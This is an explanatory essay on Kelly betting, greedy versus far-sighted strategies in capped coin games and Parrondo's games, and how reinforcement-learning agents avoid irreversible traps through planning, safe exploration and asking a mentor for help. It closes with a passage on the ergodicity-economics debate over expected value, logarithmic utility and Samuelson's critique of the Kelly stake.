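How much the far-sighted player bets depends on how many flips are left. With up to five to go, staking the whole 25 dollars is still one of the best choices, because there is too little time to reach the 250-dollar cap by small steps. The first stake is smaller in longer games. *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* lists a best first stake of 10 dollars for 20 flips, 6 dollars for 50 and 3 dollars for 150, although several stakes are often equally good. A player close to the cap also bets little when many flips remain.

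This differs from the Kelly strategy, which stakes 5 dollars on the first of 150 flips. In short games, Kelly is far too cautious for a player who wants to maximise expected money. Over 23 flips, it brings in about 35 dollars less on average than the best plan, which brings in 94.

The cap also makes expected money a good guide here, because the average can come close to $250 only if almost everyone does well. Without a cap, a few enormous prizes can produce a high average even when almost everyone loses. If Haghani and Dewey had removed the cap, the far-sighted maximiser would have gone back to staking everything. By their arithmetic, its expected wealth after 300 flips would be about 14 trillion trillion dollars, but its chance of having anything left would be about 3 in 10⁶⁷.

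### How people played

Haghani and Dewey's 61 players were mostly economics and finance students and young professionals at finance firms. They played on laptops in conference rooms and classrooms, in groups of 2 to 15, and could not talk to each other or look anything up. The instructions stated in bold that the coin had a 60% chance of heads. The players knew there was a maximum payout, but learned its size only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

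Haghani and Dewey counted the 28% of players who finished with less than 2 dollars as bust, and the 21% who finished with at least 200 dollars as having reached the maximum. The remaining half finished with 75 dollars on average, and the average payout overall was 91 dollars. In their simulations, steadily betting any fraction between 10% and 20% of the player's money succeeds 95% of the time. At 5% or 40%, the success rate falls to about 70%.

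The 28% bust rate is evidence that people bet badly on a favourable coin, but it is little evidence about what happens to players who greedily maximise expected value. A consistently greedy player stakes everything on heads from the first flip, and if all 61 players had done this, around 81% would have gone bust. Only 18 ever staked everything on a single flip, and the average stake was 15% of the player's money, which is below the Kelly stake. The players' stakes swung between too small and too large. Several players thought it best to raise their bets after losses, and 41 bet on tails at least once, which lowers expected wealth on the next flip.

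The players may also have had less chance to do well than the 95% suggests, because that figure is for 300 flips and they made only about 119 each (7,253 in total). Some of the shortfall must come from players who went bust early. Even so, in the simulations in *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, a player who always bets 20% averages 185 dollars over 119 flips, compared with 236 over 300.

Michael James on Money's *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016) also calculates the best possible average as 246.60 dollars. It objects to judging the players by the Kelly stake, because the best bets under a cap are quite different. But the players couldn't have calculated those bets, since they didn't know the cap. Haghani and Dewey take this into account, suggesting that a player who guesses that the cap is no more than 1,000 dollars should start at 10% or 15%, then bet less once the cap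 is known.

### Parrondo's two games

In the capped game, a greedy player loses by running out of money. Greedy choices can also do harm by using up the conditions that made them profitable, even when the player can't go broke. A clear example comes from two games devised by the physicist Juan Parrondo, in which a player wins or loses one unit each turn and can go into debt.

- **Game A** is a coin toss that the player wins with probability 1/2 − ε, where ε is a small bias against the player.
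- **Game B** depends on the player's capital. If it is a multiple of three, the player tosses a bad coin, which wins with probability 1/10 − ε. Otherwise the player tosses a good coin, which wins with probability 3/4 − ε.

With no bias, both games are fair in the long run. This is easy to see for A. In B, the good coin usually pushes capital upwards until it reaches a multiple of three, where the bad coin usually knocks it back by one. Capital therefore keeps moving between a multiple of three and the number just below it. Someone who plays only B ends up on a multiple of three in 5/13 of turns, or about 38.5%, instead of a third. The chance of winning is then

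(5/13) × 0.1 + (8/13) × 0.75 = 0.5.

With a positive bias, both games lose, but a player who switches between them, at random or in a fixed pattern such as ABBABB, can win. Game A raises and lowers capital about equally often. This brings the share of turns on which capital is a multiple of three back towards a third, so the player tosses B's good coin more often. In *Brownian motion and gambling*, Parrondo and Dinís (2014) calculate that with no bias, picking a game at random each turn wins 51.3% of the time.

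A single player who can choose the game does not need such tricks. The greedy rule is to play A when the player's capital is a multiple of three and B otherwise, which avoids the bad coin. With no bias, this rule gains about 0.32 units per turn, and Parrondo and Dinís call it undoubtedly the best strategy.

### One choice for many players

The greedy rule fails once many players have to play the same game. Dinis and Parrondo's *Optimal strategies in collective Parrondo games* describes a model with a very large number of players. Each turn, a random draw selects a fraction γ of them. Someone who knows how much money every player has then chooses game A or B for all the selected players. The greedy rule picks the game with the higher average gain on that turn.

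The choice depends only on π₀, the share of players whose capital is a multiple of three. With no bias, the average gain from B for those who play it is

0.5 − 1.3π₀,

and the average gain from A is zero. The greedy rule therefore chooses B whenever π₀ is below 5/13, and A otherwise. The bias lowers the gain from both games equally, so it doesn't change this threshold.

Suppose half of the players take part each turn (γ = 1/2), there is no bias, and the players start evenly spread, with a third of them on multiples of three. The greedy rule then chooses B on every turn, with the following results.

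| Turn | Share on multiples of three before the turn | Average gain of those who play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.067 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.067 |
| 3 | 36.0% | 0.031 |
| 4 | 37.4% | 0.014 |
| 5 | 38.0% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 38.45% | 0.0001 |

B is the better game on each of these turns, but playing it moves more players onto multiples of three, where they face the bad coin. The share of players there rises towards 5/13, the point at which B loses its advantage, but never reaches it, so the greedy rule never switches to A. The average total gain per player never exceeds 0.095 units, however long they play.

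The fixed pattern ABB does better than the greedy rule, which Dinis and Parrondo compare to killing the goose that laid the golden eggs. ABB uses no information about the players. Playing A earns nothing on that turn, but it spreads the players out again, so the next two turns of B are profitable. Starting from the same even spread, ABB passes the greedy rule's lifetime total on the fifth turn and keeps gaining.

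Adding a small bias turns the stall into a steady loss. The table gives the long-run gain per turn, averaged over all players, when half of them take part each turn.

| Way of choosing | No bias | Bias of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | −0.004 |
| ABB repeated | +0.018 | +0.013 |
| A or B at random | +0.013 | +0.008 |

With the bias, the greedy rule keeps choosing B even though B now loses money. The players who take part lose about 0.009 units each per turn of B. They would lose 0.010 on a turn of A, so B still looks better for the next turn. Dinis and Parrondo find the same ranking with a bias of 0.005 when 67.5% of players take part.

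Voting doesn't solve the problem. If each player votes for the game that suits their own capital, those whose capital is a multiple of three vote for A and everyone else votes for B. B wins whenever fewer than half of the players have capital that is a multiple of three, and playing B never raises that share to half. A large group that follows the majority therefore ends up playing B forever and, if the bias is positive, loses steadily. Parrondo and Dinís point out that the players would do better by all voting at random.

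### When the greedy rule works

How badly the greedy rule does depends on what fraction of the players, γ, take part each turn. Dinis and Parrondo reported that with no bias and γ = 1/2, the rule chose game B forty times in a row and then game A once, which would still bring a tiny profit. Ethier and Lee (2010), in *A discrete dynamical system for the greedy strategy at collective Parrondo games*, prove that the rule eventually chooses B forever and only breaks even. They think a rounding error in the earlier computation probably explains the occasional A.

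The same has been proved for every γ up to 2/3. Above 2/3, the greedy rule typically wins if there is no bias, although part of the argument rests on conjectures. When most players take part, one or two turns of B can push the share of players on multiples of three above 5/13. The greedy rule then selects A, which spreads the players out again. If everyone plays every turn, the greedy rule settles into the pattern ABB.

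Looking only one step ahead doesn't always give the best plan. *Optimal sequence for Parrondo games* (2014) uses backward induction to search for the best sequence and finds ABABB. With no bias and everyone taking part, this gains about 0.076 units per player per turn, compared with 0.068 for the greedy plan, ABB. Both plans have the same goal and differ only in how far they look ahead. Ethier and Lee cite a proof by Van den Broeck and Cleuren that the greedy rule is optimal for one or two players but not for three or for an infinite number.

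### Short-sightedness without non-ergodicity

The greedy rule's failure in Parrondo's games is not caused by non-ergodic rewards. A player's prospects in either game depend only on the remainder (0, 1 or 2) when their capital is divided by 3. Ethier and Lee note that under game B this remainder forms a Markov chain that can get from any value to any other and doesn't follow a fixed cycle, so the chain is ergodic. The amount won or lost on each play is also always one unit, whatever the player's capital.

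Once the greedy rule has settled on B, the rewards therefore meet the conditions that Baumann and colleagues set for asymptotic ergodicity. With a bias of 0.005 and γ = 1/2, the expected gain tends to −0.004 per turn, and so does the average gain over time for almost every player. The greedy rule lowers the expected gain because it ignores how the game played now changes the odds on later turns. A planner who maximised expected money over a long game would avoid the loss.

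Dinis and Parrondo make the point more simply with a production plant that involves no chance. While the plant runs, its output per unit of time equals its productivity, which gradually falls towards zero. While it rests, productivity recovers towards full capacity. A greedy manager runs the plant whenever productivity is positive, because a resting plant produces nothing, and so never lets productivity recover.

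Suppose full capacity is 1, productivity starts at one half, and the unit of time is how long productivity takes to fall to about 37% of its level while the plant runs. Over 10 units of time, the greedy manager produces about 0.5. The best plan produces about 2.58 by switching the plant on and off rapidly to hold productivity at one half, then running it without a break for the last 0.69 units of time. Near the deadline there is no reason to preserve productivity, just as a coin player with one flip left has no reason to save money for another bet.

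## Irreversible losses and unknown traps

The greedy plant manager can still undo the damage by letting the plant rest, but some losses can't be reversed. A state is absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves, and an absorbing state that yields little or no reward is a trap. An agent that knows where the traps are can often avoid them by planning ahead, but one that doesn't may discover a trap only by entering it.

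### Russian roulette

Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe their delivery robot as a variation on Russian roulette, a classic illustration of non-ergodicity. Suppose a revolver has six chambers and one bullet. The player spins the cylinder before each pull of the trigger and wins 1,000 units if the gun doesn't fire. The chance of surviving a pull is 5/6, so the player wins about 833 units per pull on average.

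If 600 people pull the trigger once each, about 500 of them win and the average prize is close to 833. But one person who plans to pull it 600 times can't expect 600 times as much, because the chance of surviving even 25 pulls is about 1%.

The expected total reflects this. The player collects the nth prize with probability (5/6)ⁿ, and these probabilities add up to 5 over an endless game. Expected winnings therefore never exceed 5,000, six times the expected value of a single pull, however long the player intends to go on. In the coin game, expected wealth grows for as long as the game lasts, so a player who goes by expected wealth never has a reason to stop.

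Expected winnings have a limit here only because the prize stays the same size. If the prize rose by 20% or more with each pull, the increase would offset the falling chance of surviving to collect it, and expected winnings would grow without limit. For the same reason, double or nothing on a favourable coin appeals to a player who maximises expected money, even though that game also ends in an absorbing state.

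### The delivery robot over many trips

The delivery robot's rewards do stay the same size: 90 points for each delivery by the direct route, with its 1% risk of destruction, and 80 for each delivery by the safe route. A robot that always takes the direct route completes its nth delivery with probability 0.99ⁿ, so its expected total after n trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

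This can never exceed 8,910, whereas the safe route brings in 80 points per trip for as long as the robot runs.

| Trips | Always direct, expected points | Always safe, points | Chance that the direct robot still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 99% |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 500 | 8,851 | 40,000 | 0.7% |

The safe route overtakes the direct one at 23 trips. The table is a little unfair to the direct route, though, because it compares the routes by trips, and two direct trips take as long as one safe trip. If both robots run for the same number of steps, the safe one takes the lead only after about 1,900 steps. By then it has made 95 trips and earned 7,600 points, while the direct robot has had time for 190 trips and its expected total is 7,590.

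A far-sighted robot can switch to the direct route near the end, when it has few future points left to lose. With 100 trips to make, the plan with the highest expected total takes the safe route 89 times and the direct route for the last 11, and averages about 8,052 points. If the limit is on steps instead of trips, the direct route also saves valuable time, so the best plan uses it for the last 810 steps. Under that plan, the robot has a 56% chance of being wrecked before the deadline.

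That may alarm the owner, but it follows from a reward that gives no value to a robot that still works after the deadline. In the 100-trip version, a bonus of more than 910 points for bringing the robot home intact would keep it out of the crowd on every trip. For the same reason, if the owner could replace a wrecked robot immediately for less than 910 points, destruction would no longer be a trap and the direct route would be the better choice on every trip.

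Sharing helps the coin player but not the greedy robot. If a fleet of 1,000 robots takes the direct route, about 1% of those still working stop working each round, leaving about 366 after 100 rounds. This reduces the fleet's average earnings just as it reduces one robot's expected earnings. The robot's only fault is that it optimises greedily, so planning ahead is enough to correct it, without risk aversion or a switch to logarithms.

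### How discounting brings the fault back

Reinforcement learning programs usually give less weight to later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This discounting can make a planner with no limit on how far ahead it looks behave like the greedy robot.

Suppose first that the robot discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per trip. Always taking the safe route is worth 80/(1 − γ), and always taking the direct route is worth 89.1/(1 − 0.99γ). The safe route is better only if γ is above about 0.919. At γ = 0.95, the safe route is worth 1,600 and the direct route 1,497, but at γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 800 and the direct route 817.

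Programs more often discount by time step, which favours the quicker route even more. If the robot receives its points on arrival, the safe route has the higher expected discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9992 per step. The experiments in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) used discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999. With either value, the delivery robot would drive through the crowd on every trip.

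Moldovan and Abbeel's model suggests an explanation by representing discounting as a chance of 1 − γ at each step that the process moves to an absorbing "end" state. At γ = 0.99, the robot plans as if it had a 1% chance of being switched off at every step, so it expects to lose little by being destroyed in the crowd. A robot with a fixed deadline takes the risk only near the end, but a discounting robot always expects the end to be equally close, so it takes the risk every time and is almost certain to be destroyed eventually.

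In principle, a high enough discount factor prevents this. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the known result that every decision process with finitely many states and actions has a threshold for γ above which the optimal actions stay the same. But this threshold depends on the traps. If the risk in the crowd were 0.1% per trip instead of 1%, the threshold per trip would rise from 0.919 to 0.992. A designer who doesn't know the risk can't tell whether the chosen discount factor is high enough.

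Discounting is a fault only if the owner cares more about later deliveries than the discount factor implies. Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe the relationship between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning as an open question.

### When the agent doesn't know the traps

Foresight can't protect an agent that has no information about where the danger lies. Kosoy gives an example with two actions, a and b, and two possible worlds. In one world, a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while b leads to a permanent state with no reward. In the other world, the actions are swapped. The agent can't tell the worlds apart before its first move, so whichever action it chooses traps it in one of them. Even if it chooses at random, in at least one world it has at least a 50% chance of trapping itself on that first move.

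Researchers usually judge a learning program by its regret, which is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best policy for the same world. The program counts as having learned if its average regret per step tends to zero. In Kosoy's example, no program can achieve this in both worlds, because a trapped agent loses a point at every remaining step.

Kosoy describes two common ways to get a guarantee anyway. Some researchers assume there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either return the agent to its starting state after each one or compare each episode only with the best the agent could still have done after its earlier mistakes. Under that comparison, an agent that traps itself in the first episode has no regret in later ones, because nothing better is available. Kosoy adds that programs built to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments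 eventually enter every trap they encounter.

The assumption that there are no traps is often called ergodicity, in a sense that concerns states and not rewards. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls a decision process ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one, and proves a learning guarantee for such processes. Moldovan and Abbeel describe ergodicity informally as the assumption that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. They complain that researchers present it as a harmless technical assumption, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. For example, a robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't take off again by itself.

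Recent work relaxes the assumption but doesn't remove it. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) gives a regret guarantee for processes where the agent can travel between all states, except that there may be some it will eventually leave for good whatever it does. Baumann and colleagues (2026) note that the best policy is quick to compute if every state is "escapable", meaning that the agent can get from it to the states where the best policy operates. The delivery robot's world meets neither condition, because a destroyed robot can't get back to work.

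### The exploration theorem

To be certain of finding the best policy, an agent has to keep testing alternatives, and this can be fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem to this effect. The theorem covers a very wide class of environments, all those with rewards between 0 and 1 and probabilities that a computer could calculate.

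The theorem is about "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents. In every such environment, the discounted value of the agent's actions must, with probability one, approach the best value still available to it. Past mistakes do not count against the agent. An agent in a trap that gives no reward fully meets this standard, because no other action would give it more.

Cohen and colleagues also make the No Heaven Assumption about the agent's actual environment. It rules out any course of action whose value approaches the maximum, meaning almost perfect rewards from then on. Without it, an agent that had found such rewards could safely stop exploring.

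Under these conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself.

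The proof has two steps:

1. **The agent tries everything.** Suppose it tries some plan only 10 times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one until the eleventh try, which brings perfect rewards forever. Nothing the agent has seen rules this out, and it has to become optimal in that environment too. It must therefore try again, and the same argument applies after any number of tries.
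2. **One of the tries succeeds.** If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero. With a risk of one in a thousand, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

A second theorem covers agents whose shortfall tends to zero only when averaged over time. For them, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means on a positive share of steps in the long run.

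The theorem gives no timescale for destruction, and an agent that rarely explores might last for a very long time. "Incapacitated" is also a broad category, which would include both an agent locked in a cell and one that had made itself permanently safe. Cohen and colleagues say the word doesn't suit a chess program that has no way to destroy itself.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every agent that maximises expected reward. An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can decide that an experiment isn't worth trying. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this will ever happen, and its discount factor is 0.9.

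At the start, trying the uncertain action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries that action at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up for good. It may miss a better reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. But the same reasoning can keep it from testing a plan it thinks might kill it. The theorem is therefore an argument against demanding certainty about the best policy, not against maximising expected reward over a long horizon.

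### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only if it could probably return to its starting point when recalled at a random time. The user sets a safety level, such as 98%, and the probability of return, given the agent's beliefs about the world, must be at least that high.

The agent needs a single return plan that is likely enough to work, even if it knows that a way back exists. For example, it may know that the only exit is either to the north or to the west, but not which. The risk can also depend on how often the agent visits a place, so marking each place as safe or unsafe isn't enough. At a safety level of 98%, the delivery robot could go through the crowd twice before a recall, with a 98.01% chance of surviving, but a third trip would lower that chance below 98%.

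Deciding whether any policy meets such a requirement is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter requirement that is easier to compute. It guarantees the chosen safety level but makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one small grid world, their method overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

They also simulated a rover that explored two square kilometres of Mars over 15,000 time steps. The rover could go down steep slopes that it couldn't climb back up. The table gives their measure of how much the rover learned about the terrain.

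| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the map |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. Among the other rovers, those allowed to take more risk learned more. A 100% safety requirement was impossible to meet on this terrain.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove a stronger guarantee under stricter assumptions. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, must start in a region known to be safe and be given the result of every move. It isn't given the safety of other places, but estimates it from nearby measurements by assuming that safety changes smoothly from place to place.

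SafeMDP visits a new place only if it estimates with high confidence that the place is safe and that it can get there safely and get back. With high probability, it never enters an unsafe place and still explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. In a test on a smaller piece of Martian terrain, it explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return requirement soon got stuck, and one without the safety requirement entered the crater and attempted an unsafe move.

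SafeMDP assumes that safety changes smoothly between nearby states, which limits where it works. A rover gets some warning from a slope that steepens gradually, but none from a thin crust over a hole. SafeMDP also never explores beyond a dangerous area unless there is a safe way around it.

The theorem's guarantee was also too cautious for the experiment, so Turchetta and colleagues used a looser setting that aims for safety at each step rather than over the whole run. They say Moldovan and Abbeel do the same. Small risks that an agent accepts at every step can add up, as the delivery robot's 1% does.

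### Asking someone who knows

Another solution is to let the agent ask for help. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand over any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action in each state. It doesn't have to perform well overall. For example, an adviser who acts at random qualifies if no action is dangerous.

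The agent starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. But it takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, and otherwise it asks the adviser.

In the example with two worlds, neither action passes this test at first, so the agent asks the adviser. If the adviser chooses a, the agent can rule out the world in which a is fatal. With only one world left, it never needs to ask again.

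Kosoy proves that the agent's regret grows more slowly than its planning horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret becomes only 1,000 times larger, and the number of requests for help grows about tenfold. The proof needs a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to the horizon in advance. A small risk remains because the agent discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely, and one of them could be true.

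Cohen and colleagues apply a similar idea to their much wider class of environments. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of finding the best policy, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

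Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a grid of 100 squares with rewards, walls and traps, where a trapped agent lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which all kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee is safe only when it explores, because it could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

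In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent maximises the product of these chances, which is its chance of surviving every round. Payoffs multiply here, as in the coin game, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

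"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" shows that, in general, an agent either keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family of policies that a program could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often as the run gets longer, while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

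*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains why the usual standard for learning is too weak when losses can be irreversible. Over 10,000 rounds, a total regret of 100 would normally be a good result, because the average loss is only 1% per round. But if that loss is a 1% chance of catastrophe in each round, the agent has practically no chance of surviving the run. The paper therefore requires total regret, not just the average per round, to tend to zero as runs get longer. Over 10,000 rounds, even an extra risk of one in 10,000 per round adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe, while an extra risk of one in a million adds up to about 1%.

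## Is maximising expected value the mistake?

An agent can avoid known traps by planning ahead and unknown ones by asking for help. Neither helps in the uncapped coin game, where the player who stakes everything already knows the odds and has planned to the last round. Peters and his co-authors blame the use of expected value, because it averages over histories the player will never live through. Many economists instead object that the player values each extra unit of money as much as the last. Both sides advise against staking everything and can recommend the same stake, but they disagree about why and about what to do in other gambles.

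### The case for maximising growth

Under expected utility theory, a person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much they value each level of wealth. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, proposes a different rule. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A person lives through only one history.
2. An expected value averages over many histories, so it describes what happens to that person over time only if the quantity is ergodic.
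3. The person should therefore choose whatever makes their wealth grow fastest in the long run along their own path.
4. The way wealth changes from round to round determines how to measure that growth.

The logarithm comes from the last premise. The right measure is wealth itself if each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and the logarithm of wealth if each round multiplies wealth by some factor. A gambler who moves from one kind of game to the other should switch measures, even if their attitude to risk stays the same.

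*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* generalises this. Peters and Adamou look for a function of wealth whose changes are ergodic, then maximise the expected change in that function per unit of time. Their rule still maximises an expected value, but they reject taking the expected value of a quantity that isn't ergodic.

Supporters of the growth rule see an advantage in letting the gamble determine the utility function. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* explains Peters's complaint that an economist can otherwise always pick a utility function that fits whatever a person does.

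### The expected-utility reply

A player who values money by its logarithm also refuses to stake everything. Collins, in *Ergodicity economics a primer*, works this out for someone with 100. The expected utility of the toss is

½ ln 150 + ½ ln 60 ≈ 4.55,

which is less than ln 100 ≈ 4.61. To this player, the toss is worth the same as a certain 94.87. If the player can choose a stake, they choose the Kelly stake of a quarter.

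The player has maximised an expected value throughout and come to no harm. On this view, the original player's mistake was to value money linearly. Peters and Adamou accept that the two approaches give the same answer when the utility function matches the one their method derives from the gamble. They think only their approach explains why that function should be a logarithm.

They also apply their objection to utility itself. They would advise against a gamble in which a person's utility shrinks by about 5% a round along almost every path, even though accepting raises expected utility. But in standard theory, utilities only represent what a person prefers. If accepting the gamble gives someone higher expected utility, that person prefers to accept it, even with the high chance of a bad result. Anyone who would rather refuse has different utilities from the ones in the example.

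This leaves the third premise as the main point of disagreement. Living through only one history doesn't imply that a person should maximise long-run growth. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* notes that Peters supports this goal partly by saying he would optimise it himself. Professional gamblers may share it, but people playing a friendly game of poker often don't. The essay adds that the growth rule relies on psychological assumptions of its own, namely that people care about growth and judge probabilities correctly.

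### One toss or many

The two approaches can disagree even about a single toss. Suppose a person has 100 and can accept a toss that leaves them with 150 or 60. Under the growth rule, whether they should accept depends on the later tosses. If each of those will also add 50 or take 40, they should accept, because the average gain is 5 a round. If each will multiply their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, they should refuse, even though the possible results of the present toss are the same.

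*Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* objects that the rule judges a single gamble as if the person had to keep accepting it forever and reinvest everything. It sees no way for the rule to distinguish one toss from a package of two tosses with no chance to stop in between. *Meetup Notes* similarly argues that when players can decide each round whether to continue, playing the next round isn't necessarily a mistake, even if committing to a vast number of rounds may be a terrible idea.

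That defence works for a player who will stop after a few rounds, but not for one who maximises expected money, because that player finds every toss attractive and never stops.

Expected utility theory can also take later rounds into account, as long as utility depends on final wealth. Suppose the person with 100 has logarithmic utility and knows what will happen after the toss. In one case they will receive another 400, and in the other their wealth will be multiplied by five. If they refuse the toss, they end up with 500 in both cases.

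| What happens after the toss | Final wealth after heads | Final wealth after tails | Certain sum of equal value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 is added | 550 | 460 | 503 | Accept |
| Wealth is multiplied by 5 | 750 | 300 | 474 | Refuse |

The person's utility function is the same in both rows, so a change in behaviour between additive and multiplicative settings is not by itself evidence for the growth rule.

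### Samuelson's investors

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the Kelly stake isn't right for everyone. He accepted that a Kelly investor will almost certainly end up ahead of others in a long enough game, but denied that this makes the strategy best for people whose utility isn't logarithmic. His letters described three investors: Tom, who values wealth w by its square root; Dick, by its logarithm; and Harriet, by −1/w. In his response, Ziemba adds Victor, who values money linearly, and Ida, who avoids all risk.

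In Samuelson's example, each unit invested in a stock becomes either 4 units or 0.25 units with equal probability. Harriet invests two ninths of her wealth, Dick invests half and Tom invests everything. The same preferences give the following stakes in the coin game.

| Investor | Utility of wealth w | Best stake | Path growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | Avoids all risk | 0 | 0% |
| Harriet | −1/w | About 0.125 | 0.47% |
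| Dick | ln w | 0.25 | 0.62% |
| Tom | √w | 0.5 | 0% |
| Victor | w | 1 | −5.1% |

Tom is the player whose wealth keeps returning to 100. Ziemba says someone like Tom will eventually go bankrupt, but in this game that is true only if there is a smallest possible bet.

Suppose Dick persuades Tom to use the Kelly stake for a fixed number of tosses. We can measure the cost to Tom by the guaranteed sum he would value as much as playing.

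| Tosses | Chance that the Kelly stake finishes ahead of Tom's | Worth to Tom of his own stake | Worth to Tom of the Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 101.25 | 100.94 |
| 100 | 69% | 346 | 254 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 24.8 million | 1.1 million |

As the game gets longer, the Kelly stake becomes more likely to finish ahead, but Tom also loses more by switching to it. He gives up rare histories in which his own stake would have made him far richer, and the square roots of his wealth in those histories are large enough to outweigh the many histories in which his own stake would have left him worse off.

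Dick's advice is also bad for Harriet. With her own stake, a game of 100 tosses is worth 136 to her. With the Kelly stake, the game is worth exactly 100, the same as not playing, no matter how many tosses there are.

Ziemba accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, but recommends smaller stakes in response. He agrees that the Kelly stake maximises only logarithmic utility, and his own simulation of 700 favourable bets shows that a bettor using it can lose almost everything. In that simulation, betting half the Kelly stake cut the median result from 17,269 to 8,043 but raised the worst result from 18 to 145, and the share of runs that finished ahead rose from 87% to 95%. It also made very large gains much rarer. Wealth grew more than a hundredfold in 166 of the 1,000 runs at the full Kelly stake, but in only one at half the stake.

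Ziemba also gives the example of Mohnish Pabrai, who considered investing in a company with an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of returning it and a 1% chance of losing it all. The Kelly stake was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Ziemba thinks that other opportunities and possible errors in the probabilities justify betting far less than the Kelly stake.

The two sides reach different results because they assume different goals. Samuelson's investors care about final wealth, while Peters's agent cares about growth. The economist Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, says that the Kelly stake may never come close to the best strategy if an investor's utility depends on final wealth, as in Tom's case, but becomes optimal as the game gets longer if utility depends on the growth rate achieved.

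### Typical outcomes and average outcomes

There was a similar argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. SimonM argued in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* that the Kelly stake is mainly about repeated bets. Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that almost every argument for the stake either fails or implicitly relies on logarithmic utility.

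As backward induction showed, repetition alone doesn't favour the Kelly stake. The usual derivation also involves planning for a game with equal numbers of heads and tails, because the share of heads is almost certain to be close to one half.

Demski tests this step with a fair coin that triples the amount staked on heads and loses it on tails. A player who stakes half of their wealth each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails. Starting from 100, the player finishes 100 tosses with

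- 100 after 50 heads,
- 400 after 51 heads,
- 25 after 49 heads.

The last two results are equally likely and average 212.50. The share of heads approaches one half as the game goes on, but the gap between the numbers of heads and tails does not shrink, and each extra head doubles the player's money. Planning only for the typical result ignores cases that matter a lot to someone who cares about average wealth.

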